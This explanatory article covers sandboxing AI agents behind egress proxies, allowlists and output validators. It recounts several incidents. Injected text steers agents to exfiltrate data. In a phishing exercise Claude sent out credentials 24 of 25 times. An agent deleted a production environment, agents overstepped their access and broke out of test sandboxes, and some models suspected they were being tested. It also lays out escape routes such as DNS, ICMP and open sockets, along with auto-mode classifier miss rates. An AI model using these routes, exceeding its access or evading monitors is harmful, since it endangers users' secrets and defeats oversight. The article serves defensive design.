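# Embassy-style sandboxing for AI agents: supervised network access, domain allowlists and checks on what agents write

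## What is an embassy-style sandbox, and where does the name come from?

An embassy-style sandbox is an isolated environment for an AI agent in which the agent's network traffic and file output both pass through checks that the agent does not control. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools: it runs commands, edits files or makes web requests, reads the results and chooses its next step. The sandbox separates the agent from the host, which is the machine or account being protected, but leaves two openings. The agent uses one to reach the network, under the supervision of a program outside the sandbox, and the other to hand over files, which another program checks before anyone on the host relies on them. The name comes from Agent Embassy, a small open-source project from early 2026. It is not a standard term, and many people build with the same components without using it.

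### An agent with its user's own access

Agents need network access to be of much use. According to simedw's blog post *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* (2026), an agent has to call its model provider's API (the web interface through which programs send text to the model and get text back), and it usually also has to fetch documentation, copy public code or search for something. An open connection allows all of this, but it also lets the agent send its user's secrets to any server, or query the internal address where a machine rented from Amazon looks up data about itself.

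Files and commands raise the same difficulty. In *Sandboxing AI Agents*, the essay that presents Agent Embassy, developer Ashita Orbis writes that an agent usually has the same privileges as its operator. Such an agent can read SSH keys (files used to log in to other machines), environment variables and stored passwords, and it can run any command its operator could.

The essay opens with an agent named Rufio, which scanned a public library of skills (packages of instructions and code that agents install to learn a task) and found a credential stealer in one of 286. That 0.35% rate comes from one scan of one library, which Ashita Orbis reports second-hand, so it doesn't show how common such skills are. More importantly, anyone who installed that skill on an ordinary set-up gave it access to everything the operator could access.

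An agent can also cause damage without an attacker. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how Kiro, a coding assistant used at Amazon, deleted the environment of the Cost Explorer service in December 2025 while running with the same full access as the engineer who had launched it. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it has an interest in telling the story this way. But whatever the details of this case, an agent with a person's access can delete anything that person could delete by mistake, and can do it faster.

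Cutting the agent off from the internet entirely would solve this problem, but it would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Ashita Orbis calls an agent without internet access "a very expensive autocomplete". An embassy-style sandbox instead keeps the agent's capabilities and puts a checkpoint in front of each one.

### Three containers

The checkpoints are built from ordinary infrastructure. A container is a program, or a group of programs, that runs with its own view of the files, network and other processes on a machine. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can undo the separation. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so it uses more resources but is harder to break out of. A proxy receives another program's network requests and can forward or refuse them. The simplest rule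 for a proxy is an allowlist, under which it forwards requests to listed destinations and refuses all others.

Agent Embassy runs three containers side by side. The agent runs in one of them, which Ashita Orbis has tightly restricted. The root filesystem, which holds the operating system and installed programs, is read-only. The agent runs as an ordinary user, without the special privileges that Linux calls capabilities and with no way to gain them. The container is limited to 2 gigabytes of memory and 100 processes, so that a runaway program cannot use up the host's resources. The agent gets some temporary scratch space, an inbox directory that it can read but not change, and an outbox directory where it can write.

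The agent has no direct route to the internet. It is connected only to an internal network, which it shares with a container running Squid, a widely used open-source proxy. That container is also connected to an external network that leads to the internet. Environment variables point the agent's programs to the proxy. A program that ignores them still can't reach the internet directly, because the internal network has no other exit. Security engineers call a proxy used this way an egress proxy, where egress means traffic leaving the sandbox. The four-line example configuration allows access to OpenAI's API and GitHub, the code-hosting site, and refuses everything else.

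The last container holds the validator, a Python script that watches the outbox for new files. It checks each file against a short set of rules, for example that it contains nothing that looks like a private key. If a file fails, the script moves it to a rejects folder with a report of the reason.

All of this fits into four configuration files totaling about 220 lines. Ashita Orbis considers the short length a security property because a person can read the whole policy and see what it permits. No command generates safe defaults, so the operator has to list the domains the agent needs. Orbis argues that anyone who cannot do so does not understand the agent well enough to deploy it.

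The first version fell short of this. Ashita Orbis built it in a day in late January 2026, when Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened and people rushed to connect their agents to it. It had the stripped-down container, the inbox and the outbox, but not the proxy, which was misconfigured and which Orbis bypassed to get the agent running. Orbis acknowledges in the essay that this was the wrong decision, because a compromised skill could have sent data anywhere. People bypass protections that keep their agents from working, as the designer did here on the first day.

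### One task, from inbox to operator

Suppose an operator wants a comparison of two open-source libraries. The operator writes the request in a file and puts it in the inbox. The agent can read the file but not alter it, so even a compromised agent cannot rewrite its instructions or plant something in the inbox for the operator to find.

The agent first sends the request to the language model it runs on. The message goes through Squid, which forwards it because the model provider's address is on the allowlist. When a request is encrypted, Squid in its ordinary mode can read the name of the destination and measure how much data passes, but it can't read the contents. It can therefore block the request based on its destination, but not on what the agent wrote.

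Next the agent downloads the two libraries from GitHub, which is also on the list. Suppose the documentation of one library contains a prompt injection, hidden text that an agent can mistake for its user's instructions, and this text tells the agent to upload its files to a website that isn't on the list. The model may well obey, but Squid then refuses the connection and the files stay where they are. If the hidden text had named a GitHub address instead, Squid would have allowed the connection. Ashita Orbis acknowledges that an agent under someone else's influence can still make harmful requests to the permitted services.

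The agent saves its comparison in the outbox, and the validator reads the file. It checks only the text, without access to the task, the web pages or the connection that Squid refused a minute earlier. The file goes to the rejects if it contains an API key in a format that the rules cover, but a false claim about one of the libraries will pass. Only the operator can compare the result with the request and judge whether the work is any good.

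The boundary between the agent and these checks is a trust boundary, where anything from a less trusted component must be checked. The agent can influence the validator only through the directory they share, but it writes every byte the validator reads there, so a bug in the validator's file handling could let the agent affect its decisions. Ashita Orbis's claim that the agent cannot influence those decisions, because the two have no contact beyond the directory, is therefore slightly too strong.

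The essay describes a scan before the operator uses a file "in the intended workflow", and a folder for rejected files but none for approved ones. An operator who opens the outbox before the scan would read unchecked output. Moving approved files to a separate folder, and collecting files only from there, would prevent this with little effort.

The essay also describes how a validator that cannot tell whether a file is safe could hold it in quarantine, neither approved nor rejected, until somebody looks at it. Ashita Orbis credits this idea to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and treats it as what distinguishes the pattern from just putting an agent in a container. A summary at the top of the page, written by Anthropic's model Claude, lists quarantine among the architecture's features, but the author says further down that the current validator only accepts or rejects files.

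### An embassy turned inside out

In diplomacy, an embassy protects the ambassador from the host country. Ashita Orbis points out that the sandbox does the reverse and protects the host from the ambassador. The ambassador here is the agent, which has powers its operator granted and intentions nobody can fully verify.

Despite the reversal, the agent still resembles an embassy in dealing with its surroundings through a small number of official channels. The difference is who controls those channels. By treaty, a host country may not open a foreign mission's diplomatic bag, but in Agent Embassy the host inspects everything the agent puts in the outbox, which exists for that purpose. A reader who takes the name at face value would wrongly expect the agent to have some immunity.

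### Earlier embassies in computing

The name came from a conversation between Ashita Orbis and Claude. While Orbis was sketching the inbox, the outbox and the proxy, Claude suggested a framing that would cover the trust relationship as well as the network layout. Orbis then asked GPT-5.2 whether anyone had used the word before. GPT-5.2 answered that an "Embassy pattern" already existed in the literature on multi-agent systems, but Orbis could not verify the citation it gave.

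The machine-written summary traces the pattern to a 2006 paper in *Communications of the ACM*, but the author's own text names no such paper. The summary may have repeated the chatbot's unverified citation as fact, though the page doesn't contain enough to confirm this. The author names other precursors and says that one of them, 1999 work by Hayden, Carrick and Yang, explicitly used the embassy terminology.

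Kolp, Do and colleagues' undated paper *From Social Designs to Multi-Agent Architectures*, whose latest references are from 2003, supports that lead indirectly. It cites Hayden, Carrick and Yang as an inspiration and defines its own Embassy pattern. In that literature, an "agent" is any autonomous program that cooperates with others; language models of today's kind did not exist. In the pattern, an outside agent asks an embassy agent for a service that some local agent provides. If the embassy grants the request, the outsider may submit messages. The embassy translates them into a standard vocabulary, forwards them to the local agent and passes the result back. The same catalogue contains brokers, matchmakers and mediators, and the embassy differs from them mainly in its position at the border between local and outside agents.

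Ashita Orbis says that the earlier embassy was meant for translation, while the new one is meant for containment and adds the assumption that the agent may be compromised. This is a mostly fair contrast with the embassy described by Kolp and colleagues, although theirs already controls who is admitted. Their embassy also handles outsiders trying to get in to use a service, while Agent Embassy handles an agent inside trying to reach the outside.

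The assumption of a hostile guest is older than 2026, though. In *Embassies*, Howell, Parno and Douceur (2013) proposed a replacement for the way web browsers run applications. Each application would run on the user's computer in a sealed container of low-level code and communicate with the outside only through internet packets, as a tenant in a shared data centre does. Their stated aim was to let users click on any link safely, even if doing so let in a hostile party. They explain in a footnote that an embassy is an enclave that carries out the will of its home country, and that the host territory lets several operate side by side in isolation. Their applications are embassies in this usual sense because they act for their vendors, and the host stays safe because its interface with them has only 30 system calls.

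Howell and colleagues' design does not need a list of permitted destinations, because each application runs its own vendor's code and is meant to talk to that vendor's servers. An AI agent, however, holds the user's files and also reads text from strangers. That combination makes the outgoing connection the dangerous part, so isolating the program is no longer enough.

Neither older use has settled the meaning of the word. *The Civilization Framework* (September 2026), a paper on communication between people's personal groups of agents, has an "Embassy Protocol" in which the embassy is an always-on mailbox that contains no agents. It receives and stores incoming messages and issues receipts, so that the agents themselves can be offline. A search for "embassy" and "agents" will find several unrelated designs and miss most of the relevant ones.

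### The same parts under other names

Ashita Orbis archived Agent Embassy in March 2026. In Ashita Orbis' *The Container That Forgot to Stop* (2026), a post-mortem of the 37-day run that ended that month, the author concludes that the containment worked but that a further layer, for observing the agent and extracting useful results from it, did not. The project matters more as an unusually compact description of something other people were building at the same time than as software. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* (2026), also from March, describes a virtual machine on a Mac, a Squid proxy with a custom allowlist, and firewall rules that force all traffic through the proxy, but it doesn't use the word "embassy".

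Larger companies have also built sandboxes for agents. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, about three months before Agent Embassy existed. Docker sells Docker Sandboxes, which run coding agents in small virtual machines. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* covers agents that run on GitLab's servers or its customers' servers.

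| System | What isolates the agent | Its route to the network | How its files reach the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Embassy | A container, on the host's kernel | Squid with an allowlist | An outbox, with a validator |
| Claude Code, on the user's machine | Restrictions that the operating system enforces | A proxy outside the sandbox, which asks the user about new domains | The agent edits the working directory itself |
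| Docker Sandboxes | A virtual machine with its own kernel | A proxy on the host, which refuses by default | The agent edits the user's files, or works on a private copy |
| GitLab | Anthropic's sandbox software, inside a job's container | An allowlist of domains | The agent writes to the job's directory and a temporary folder |

All four supervise network access. Anthropic says this has to be combined with limits on files, because without a network barrier a compromised agent could send out the user's SSH keys, and without a file barrier it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Checks on output are much rarer. None of the three companies describes a program that scans finished files as Agent Embassy's validator does. Docker leaves the job to the user, warning them to review changes before running any code the agent has modified. The nearest equivalent is in the hosted version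 of Claude Code, where a separate proxy handles the agent's communication with GitHub and verifies, among other things, that the agent is sending its changes to the right branch. Several of these products meet only half of the strict definition given at the start, which requires checks on both traffic and files.

The hosted Claude Code and Docker Sandboxes both go further than the original by keeping secrets outside the sandbox and adding them to requests at the proxy. The agent can then use a password or key without ever holding it. This is usually called credential brokering, and Ashita Orbis describes nothing like it.

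GitLab builds on Anthropic's sandbox software, so the resemblance between the products is also weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks. GitLab differs in that, if the software is missing or cannot start, it runs the agent anyway by default. It logs a warning, and the agent can access anything the machine running the job can reach. Engineers call this failing open. An administrator can tick a box to make the job stop instead, which is called failing closed.

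## Which threats is it built to contain?

Credentials are often the most valuable things on a developer's machine. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, such machines often hold many secrets and much intellectual property, sometimes in the folder where the agent is working. Files also need protection because an agent can delete or corrupt them. Both credentials and files can also give access to other systems. For example, an SSH key copied from a laptop can be used to log in to every server that accepts it.

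### Who might cause the harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the possible causes of harm into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

Users may ask an agent for something harmful on purpose, or they may tell it to skip an annoying check or run a destructive command they don't understand. A sandbox limits careless users better than determined ones. The person who runs Agent Embassy also writes its allowlist and can widen it at any time. A company can take that power away from its staff, and NVIDIA recommends company-wide lists of forbidden destinations and files that individual users cannot override.

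Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples from the company's incident log. Claude deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. It distinguishes overeagerness from honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, and from misalignment, where a model pursues its own goal. In March the company wrote that it did not see misalignment in practice. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to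 three organisations' real systems during security tests.

The proxy blocks requests to forbidden addresses whether the agent is eager, mistaken or hostile, so operators don't have to know which. They also can't count on better models to remove the problem, because Anthropic points out that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

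External attackers mostly work through what the agent reads. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such an attacker can send the agent a message, or plant text in a skill, file or website that the agent will use. It also assumes that the attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings, including the names of its tools, but has no direct access to the machine. Pirch and colleagues treat the language model as completely untrusted because they don't expect anyone to make models resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future. In their view, an agent's protections should hold even when somebody has tricked the model, just as an operating system should stay secure even when somebody tricks a user into installing malware.

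Pirch and colleagues developed this assumption for personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which users extend with other people's skills. They explicitly exclude coding agents, but the assumption carries over well. In all four assistants they examined, file access controls ran at the same privilege level as the processing of incoming text, so nothing separated the controls from the component most exposed to attack. An embassy-style sandbox puts a trust boundary between the agent and the sandbox's proxy and validator. Attackers can still target the proxy itself with conventional methods, and Anthropic includes such attacks in the same category.

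### Why network and file limits need each other

Suppose hidden text on a web page has taken control of an agent that is working in a project folder.

If the sandbox limits only files, the agent cannot touch anything outside the folder. But it has to read the folder to do its job, and it can send any API tokens or unpublished code it finds there to the attacker's server. This unauthorised transfer of data is called exfiltration. NVIDIA also warns of remote shells, connections through which an attacker types commands on the machine directly. With a remote shell, the attacker can spend hours looking for a gap in the file limits instead of relying on one piece of planted text.

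If the sandbox limits only the network, the connection to the attacker's server fails, but the agent can still write wherever its user can. That includes the shell startup file, which holds commands that run each time the user opens a terminal window. A command added there will later run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so it can bypass the proxy and send out anything the user can read.

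With both limits in place, the stolen token has no direct route to the attacker, and the planted command never reaches a place where the host would run it automatically. An embassy-style sandbox checks the two remaining exits, which are the permitted domains and the files the agent legitimately hands over.

A sandbox may limit which files an agent can write, read or both, and one that limits only writing can leave secrets readable. NVIDIA's mandatory controls limit network access and block the agent from writing outside the working folder or changing its own configuration files. NVIDIA recommends limits on reading but does not require them. The sandbox that Anthropic describes for Claude Code likewise allows reads while confining writes to the working folder. In such a set-up, only the network limit keeps an attacker from obtaining a credentials file stored outside that folder. Agent Embassy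 is stricter, because its container has no access to the operator's other files.

### The phishing exercise

An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed what can happen when neither limit is in place. A researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked routine, but its set-up steps included instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 retries of the prompt, Claude completed the exfiltration 24 times.

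The 24 of 25 figure comes from one prompt at one company, and Anthropic doesn't say which model it used, so it is not a general rate for attacks of this kind. The reason for the failure applies more widely. Anthropic's defences inside the model rely on the user's intent. In an ordinary prompt injection, the agent's actions don't match what the user asked for, as when the user wants a summary and the agent starts sending passwords to a stranger. Here the user had typed the instruction, so there was no mismatch to find. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

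The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a model that decides in place of the user whether an action may go ahead, has the same dependence built in. Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and requests the agent issues). Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because they can carry hostile instructions. This defends well against a planted file, because sending secrets to an unknown address conflicts with the user's request whatever prompted it. But the classifier judges every action against the user's messages, and in the phishing exercise the user's message was the attack.

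Either of two limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the theft. Without access to the credentials folder, the agent would have had nothing to send. A proxy that refused connections to unlisted addresses would have blocked the transfer, no matter who wanted it.

Anthropic has since tried to close the gap on the model side too. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) lists exfiltration among the "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user requests them. The classifier must still recognise exfiltration, whereas a proxy only has to compare an address with a list.

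After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. A prompt written to pass through a user could now reach those agents directly, as an ordinary injection. So the team added a marker string to the thread that would show if any agent picked it up.

### What an agent can reach and what it tends to do

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Training and classifiers lower the likelihood of a failure, but an agent that misbehaves anyway still has all of its access. A sandbox limits the blast radius without changing how the agent tends to behave.

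Anthropic's figures for those tendencies come from several different tests, so they do not form a single trend:

| Source and date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Auto mode's classifier, on 52 overeager actions from real sessions | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | The classifier, on 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Missed 5.7% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 or later | Claude Opus 4.7, on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan | About 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts |
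| Anthropic, August 2026 | The classifier, on dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | Missed 11% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The classifier, on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, on 72 injection scenarios run 10 times each | No attack succeeded |

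The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate, largely because the classifier does not monitor file edits. Anthropic had openly chosen to let the agent in auto mode edit files within a project without a classifier check, because the user can review the changes afterwards.

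The zero in the last row is impressive, but Trajectory Labs, the outside company Anthropic commissioned to run the test, had optimised the attacks against the older Opus 4.7. A real attacker can adapt to the current model and keep trying. Repetition alone could explain the rise to 5–6% for Opus 4.7, since independent attempts that each succeed 0.1% of the time would produce at least one success in about 9.5% of runs of 100 attempts.

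Newer models do better on comparable tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on another Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts with Opus 5, compared with 5.5% with Opus 4.8. OpenAI's models are also vulnerable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in material that GPT-5.6 Sol processed succeeded 3.77% of the time.

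Progress against one threat does not guarantee progress against the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. But in the same round of testing, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. The upgrade may therefore suit an operator worried about outside attackers better than one worried about misuse by users.

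The latest figures measure how the model itself behaves. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by leaving it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models, except its sibling Fable 5.2, to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

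In March 2026 the developer Simon Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are not deterministic, and that he trusted fixed limits on files and connections far more. That preference is sound for anything an operator must not lose. But errors in a deterministic rule also repeat, so an allowlist that is too broad will let the same bad request through every time.

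### What the design leaves open

Ashita Orbis writes that the sandbox makes prompt injection "survivable, not impossible". A manipulated agent can still damage files in its workspace or write a misleading report that the validator passes. NVIDIA excludes inaccurate or manipulated output from its guidance and leaves the user to deal with it.

An agent can also do harm through permitted services. In one case reported to Anthropic by an outside party, a manipulated agent sent a user's files to an attacker's account on a service that the allowlist had to permit. The agent's permissions on each service therefore matter as much as the list, because an agent that can only read a database can do much less damage than one that can change it. Anthropic's deployment documentation similarly warns about agents that hold broad credentials for an allowed domain.

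A container starts from an image, which is a package of files and programs. If an attacker has tampered with the image, the sandbox's restrictions still apply, but the attacker controls what the agent does within them from the start. Orbis advises operators to specify the exact image version they use and verify its digest, a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents. Packages that the agent installs later carry the same risk. Willison noted that auto mode's default rules allowed an agent to install a project's listed dependencies, which offers no protection against a compromised release if the project hasn't specified exact versions.

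Finally, an agent can run up a large bill without breaking any rule. If it calls a paid model in a loop, the proxy forwards every request because the provider's domain is on the allowlist, and the container's limits on memory and processes don't prevent this. The proxy could limit the rate of requests, but Agent Embassy's default configuration doesn't, so the operator has to add that limit.

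## How is an agent's traffic forced through one supervised channel?

A proxy can refuse or log only the requests that reach it. The operator therefore has to make sure all of the agent's traffic goes through the proxy, including traffic from programs that ignore it or are designed to avoid it.

Most set-ups begin with environment variables, which are named settings that a program can read when it starts. Two of them, HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY, hold the proxy's address. Most software that makes web requests uses them, including the download tool curl and the code libraries that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. But a program can bypass the proxy by opening its own network connection, which simedw shows takes only a few lines of Python. An agent can write those lines or change the variables. simedw's production system still sets the variables because programs that use them then need no extra configuration,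 but its security comes from a network that carries packets only to the proxy.

The first deployment of Agent Embassy, which ran without its proxy, shows that other restrictions can't make up for a missing network control. The separate inbox and outbox protected the operator's files, and removing special privileges made it harder for the agent to gain control of the machine, but neither affects outgoing connections. Ashita Orbis reports no theft of data. The gap would have been easy to overlook, though, because a well-behaved agent works just as well without a proxy. The simplest test is to attempt a direct connection from inside the sandbox and check that it fails.

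### Removing the other routes

Agent Embassy puts the agent on an internal Docker network, which removes its direct route to the internet. The host's kernel enforces this separation, so it doesn't depend on how programs in the container behave.

simedw found such a network better than variables alone but still incomplete. The agent can connect to any port that the proxy's container exposes, and to any other container that someone later attaches to the network. It may also be able to reach services on the host, which has its own address on the network. Linux applies one set of firewall rules to traffic passing through a machine and another to traffic addressed to the machine itself, so an operator who blocks only the former leaves the host reachable. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, can be a further gap because firewall rules written for IPv4 don't apply to it.

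Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code gives the agent's commands even less network access. Their only route to the internet is a Unix-domain socket, an endpoint through which two programs on the same machine exchange data without a network. The socket connects them to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. Because the sandbox has no network of its own, the commands can't contact neighbouring containers or reach the host through a network address.

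Other sockets can undo this, because many system services take commands through Unix sockets. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that access to Docker's control socket would in effect give the agent access to the host. GitLab, which uses the same sandbox software, has a setting, off by default, that opens every Unix socket on the host.

Anthropic's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in file tools follow a separate permission system. Users can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox, and those commands can reach the network without going through the proxy.

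With a container network, the operator can close the remaining gaps with firewall rules in the host's kernel. In simedw's production system, every agent run gets its own virtual network and rules. The rules permit only one destination, the proxy's address and port. The kernel drops all ICMP packets, which carry diagnostic messages such as pings, because an agent could hide data in them. It also drops UDP, which most name lookups use, and limits how many connections the agent can open and how quickly. A separate rule blocks access to the host except at the proxy's port, and simedw has disabled IPv6. CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, describes a similar design in which the web server NGINX acts as the proxy and the kernel drops all other outgoing traffic.

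The kernel can also redirect connections to the proxy instead of dropping them, by rewriting the destination of each packet. Programs that ignore the proxy variables then keep working, whereas under simedw's rules their connections fail. The drop rule is still needed, because any traffic that the redirect rule doesn't match would otherwise leave directly.

This setup assumes an ordinary container. simedw specifies that the sandbox must not run in privileged mode, administer networks, share the host's network connection or change the host's firewall. An operator who grants any of these powers, perhaps to get a tool working, may remove the restriction even without changing the firewall rules.

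A firewall can't replace the proxy either. It can permit connections to a model provider's address, but it can't distinguish one API call from another or add the right key to a request. simedw uses the firewall to force traffic through the proxy, which controls what happens to it.

### Name lookup as a separate way out

Before a program can contact a server by name, it has to find the server's numerical address. It sends the name to a resolver, a service that looks up addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS). If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it passes the query on until the query reaches a name server that the domain's owner controls.

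A DNS query contains a name that the program chose, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive data in the names under that domain that a compromised agent looks up. The agent never connects to the attacker's server, and the proxy never receives a web request to refuse. Each lookup carries little data, but an API key is short enough to send this way.

Docker attaches its own resolver to containers on an internal network, so simedw treats DNS as a possible leak even there. Docker's version and configuration determine whether that resolver forwards queries to the internet. Ashita Orbis's essay doesn't discuss DNS, so anyone who copies Agent Embassy's layout should also test whether queries are forwarded.

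simedw's solution is to give the sandbox no DNS at all. The container has no working resolver settings, the firewall drops lookup traffic, and a local file tells programs where to find the proxy. The agent sends the proxy a request that names the destination, and the proxy looks up the address. Some programs need to be told about this arrangement. Claude Code, for example, needs a setting that stops it from looking up destinations itself.

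Moving lookups to the proxy also helps against attacks in which a permitted name leads to a forbidden address, such as a private machine on the operator's network. This can happen because a domain's owner decides which address the name stands for and can change it at any time. simedw's proxy refuses a name if any of its addresses is private or local, and otherwise connects to the address it checked instead of looking the name up again.

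Some tools do their own DNS lookups. For these, the operator can provide one resolver and block access to all others. The resolver should answer only for names on the allowlist and refuse the rest without forwarding them. Restricting names matters more than restricting resolvers, because an agent can put data in the name it looks up, and a resolver that forwards every query sends that data out no matter who runs it. A wildcard entry, which permits every name under a domain, weakens the restriction because the resolver then has to forward names that the agent makes up.

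The operator can also limit DNS lookups to address records. This reduces the data that can enter the sandbox by blocking other record types, such as TXT records, which hold free text that an attacker could use to send instructions to the agent. It does little to stop data from leaving.

### Checking each network call

A firewall filters packets after a program has sent them. A sandbox can intervene earlier, when the program asks the kernel for a connection by making a system call. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents an open-source Linux sandbox that works this way and needs neither containers nor administrator rights.

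In Sandlock, the kernel alone enforces rules that are fixed in advance, such as which folders the agent may read. When a decision depends on what the program is doing at that moment, the kernel refers the system call to a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox.

When the agent runs a script that tries to connect to a server, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the destination address out of the script's memory, checks the copy against the allowlist and, if the destination is permitted, makes the connection on the script's behalf. It never lets the original call continue, because the kernel would then read the address from the script's memory again, and another part of the script could have replaced it after the check.

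Sandlock looks up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses that address for the whole run. This prevents a domain's owner from redirecting the agent later. As a result, Sandlock doesn't support wildcard names, since every entry has to correspond to an address the supervisor can check. A service that changes its address during a long run could also become unreachable.

Because the supervisor is a program, the policy can change while the agent works. An operator can allow network access while the agent installs packages, then withdraw it before the agent runs the downloaded code. Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions, so that the stage that reads untrusted text has no network access. The operator has to choose a sensible split, and Wang and Zheng add that a compromised stage can still influence later ones through the data it passes on.

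Sandlock followed its policy in all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks of file access, network access and resource limits. It blocked a connection to a server that wasn't on the allowlist and permitted one to a server that was. These checks show that the rules take effect, but they don't test how well the supervisor withstands a deliberate attack. Wang and Zheng assume that the supervisor and the host's kernel can be trusted, and they exclude kernel flaws from their claims.

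### What an agent gains by taking over the sandbox

The value of each mechanism depends on what remains once the agent, or an attacker directing it, controls everything inside the sandbox.

| Mechanism | Where the enforcing code runs | What still restricts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy variables | In each program, inside the sandbox | Nothing |
| Internal container network | The host's kernel | It has no direct route out, but may have side paths such as DNS |
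| Unix-domain socket | The host's operating system, with a proxy outside the sandbox | The proxy's rules, unless another useful socket is open |
| Firewall that permits only the proxy | The host's kernel | The proxy's rules |
| Sandlock | The host's kernel and a supervisor process | The supervisor's rules |
| Virtual machine with network rules outside it | The host | The outside rules, even if the agent controls its own kernel |

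All of these methods except the virtual machine normally leave the agent using the host's kernel, and a single flaw in that kernel could defeat them. Sandlock controls traffic more finely than a firewall does, but that doesn't make it harder to break out of. simedw reduces the risk with gVisor, which places a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. For hostile code from several customers on one machine, Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly.

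An agent in a virtual machine can take over the kernel and delete every firewall rule there, but its packets still pass through a virtual network card whose other end is on the host. Network rules therefore belong on the host. To get past them, the agent would have to break out of the virtual machine or find a flaw in the proxy.

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) describes a microVM sandbox for Macs and assumes that the agent has full privileges inside it. The main network control is a kill switch that, when on, blocks all outgoing traffic except requests to Anthropic's API, so Claude Code can still reach its model. Switching it off requires the user's approval. A proxy on the host adds Claude's login credentials to requests, so the credentials stay out of the sandbox after the first login.

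SideKernel does not yet have an allowlist that users can extend, a log of the servers an agent has contacted or a way to view the agent's name lookups. A user whose agent needs one website besides Anthropic's API has to give it access to every website. Prasakis, who built SideKernel, compared it with Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM. All four offered allowlists, though only Docker Sandboxes listed the domains that an agent had contacted. These results count against SideKernel, so bias is unlikely to explain them.

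It is less clear how well the kill switch would work if an agent took full control of the virtual machine. The software that runs the virtual machine enforces the block, and by Prasakis's criteria that is the right place to do it. But a helper program inside the virtual machine also helps operate the switch, and an agent with full privileges would control that program too. The block is safe only if the host never relies on the helper program to confirm the user's approval. SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

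SideKernel also forwards traffic in the other direction. When a program in the sandbox opens a port, SideKernel automatically makes that port available on the Mac. This is convenient for testing a website, but Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this forwarding to offer a harmful service to programs on the Mac.

When an agent runs in an ordinary virtual machine, its supervisor usually runs on the host, where an agent that breaks out can reach it. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) note in *Airlock* that agents have already escaped from both containers and virtual machines. Their design moves the supervisor into a separate virtual machine. The agent's and supervisor's machines are both confidential virtual machines, which means the processor protects their memory from all other software on the computer, including the host's operating system.

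The agent's machine contains the agent, its tools and its kernel. The supervisor's machine contains the policy, the real credentials, the log and the network card. Trusted firmware, the low-level software beneath both operating systems, lets the agent's machine share memory only with the supervisor's. The agent's machine can communicate with the outside only through two devices, one for network connections and one for files, and the supervisor's machine operates both.

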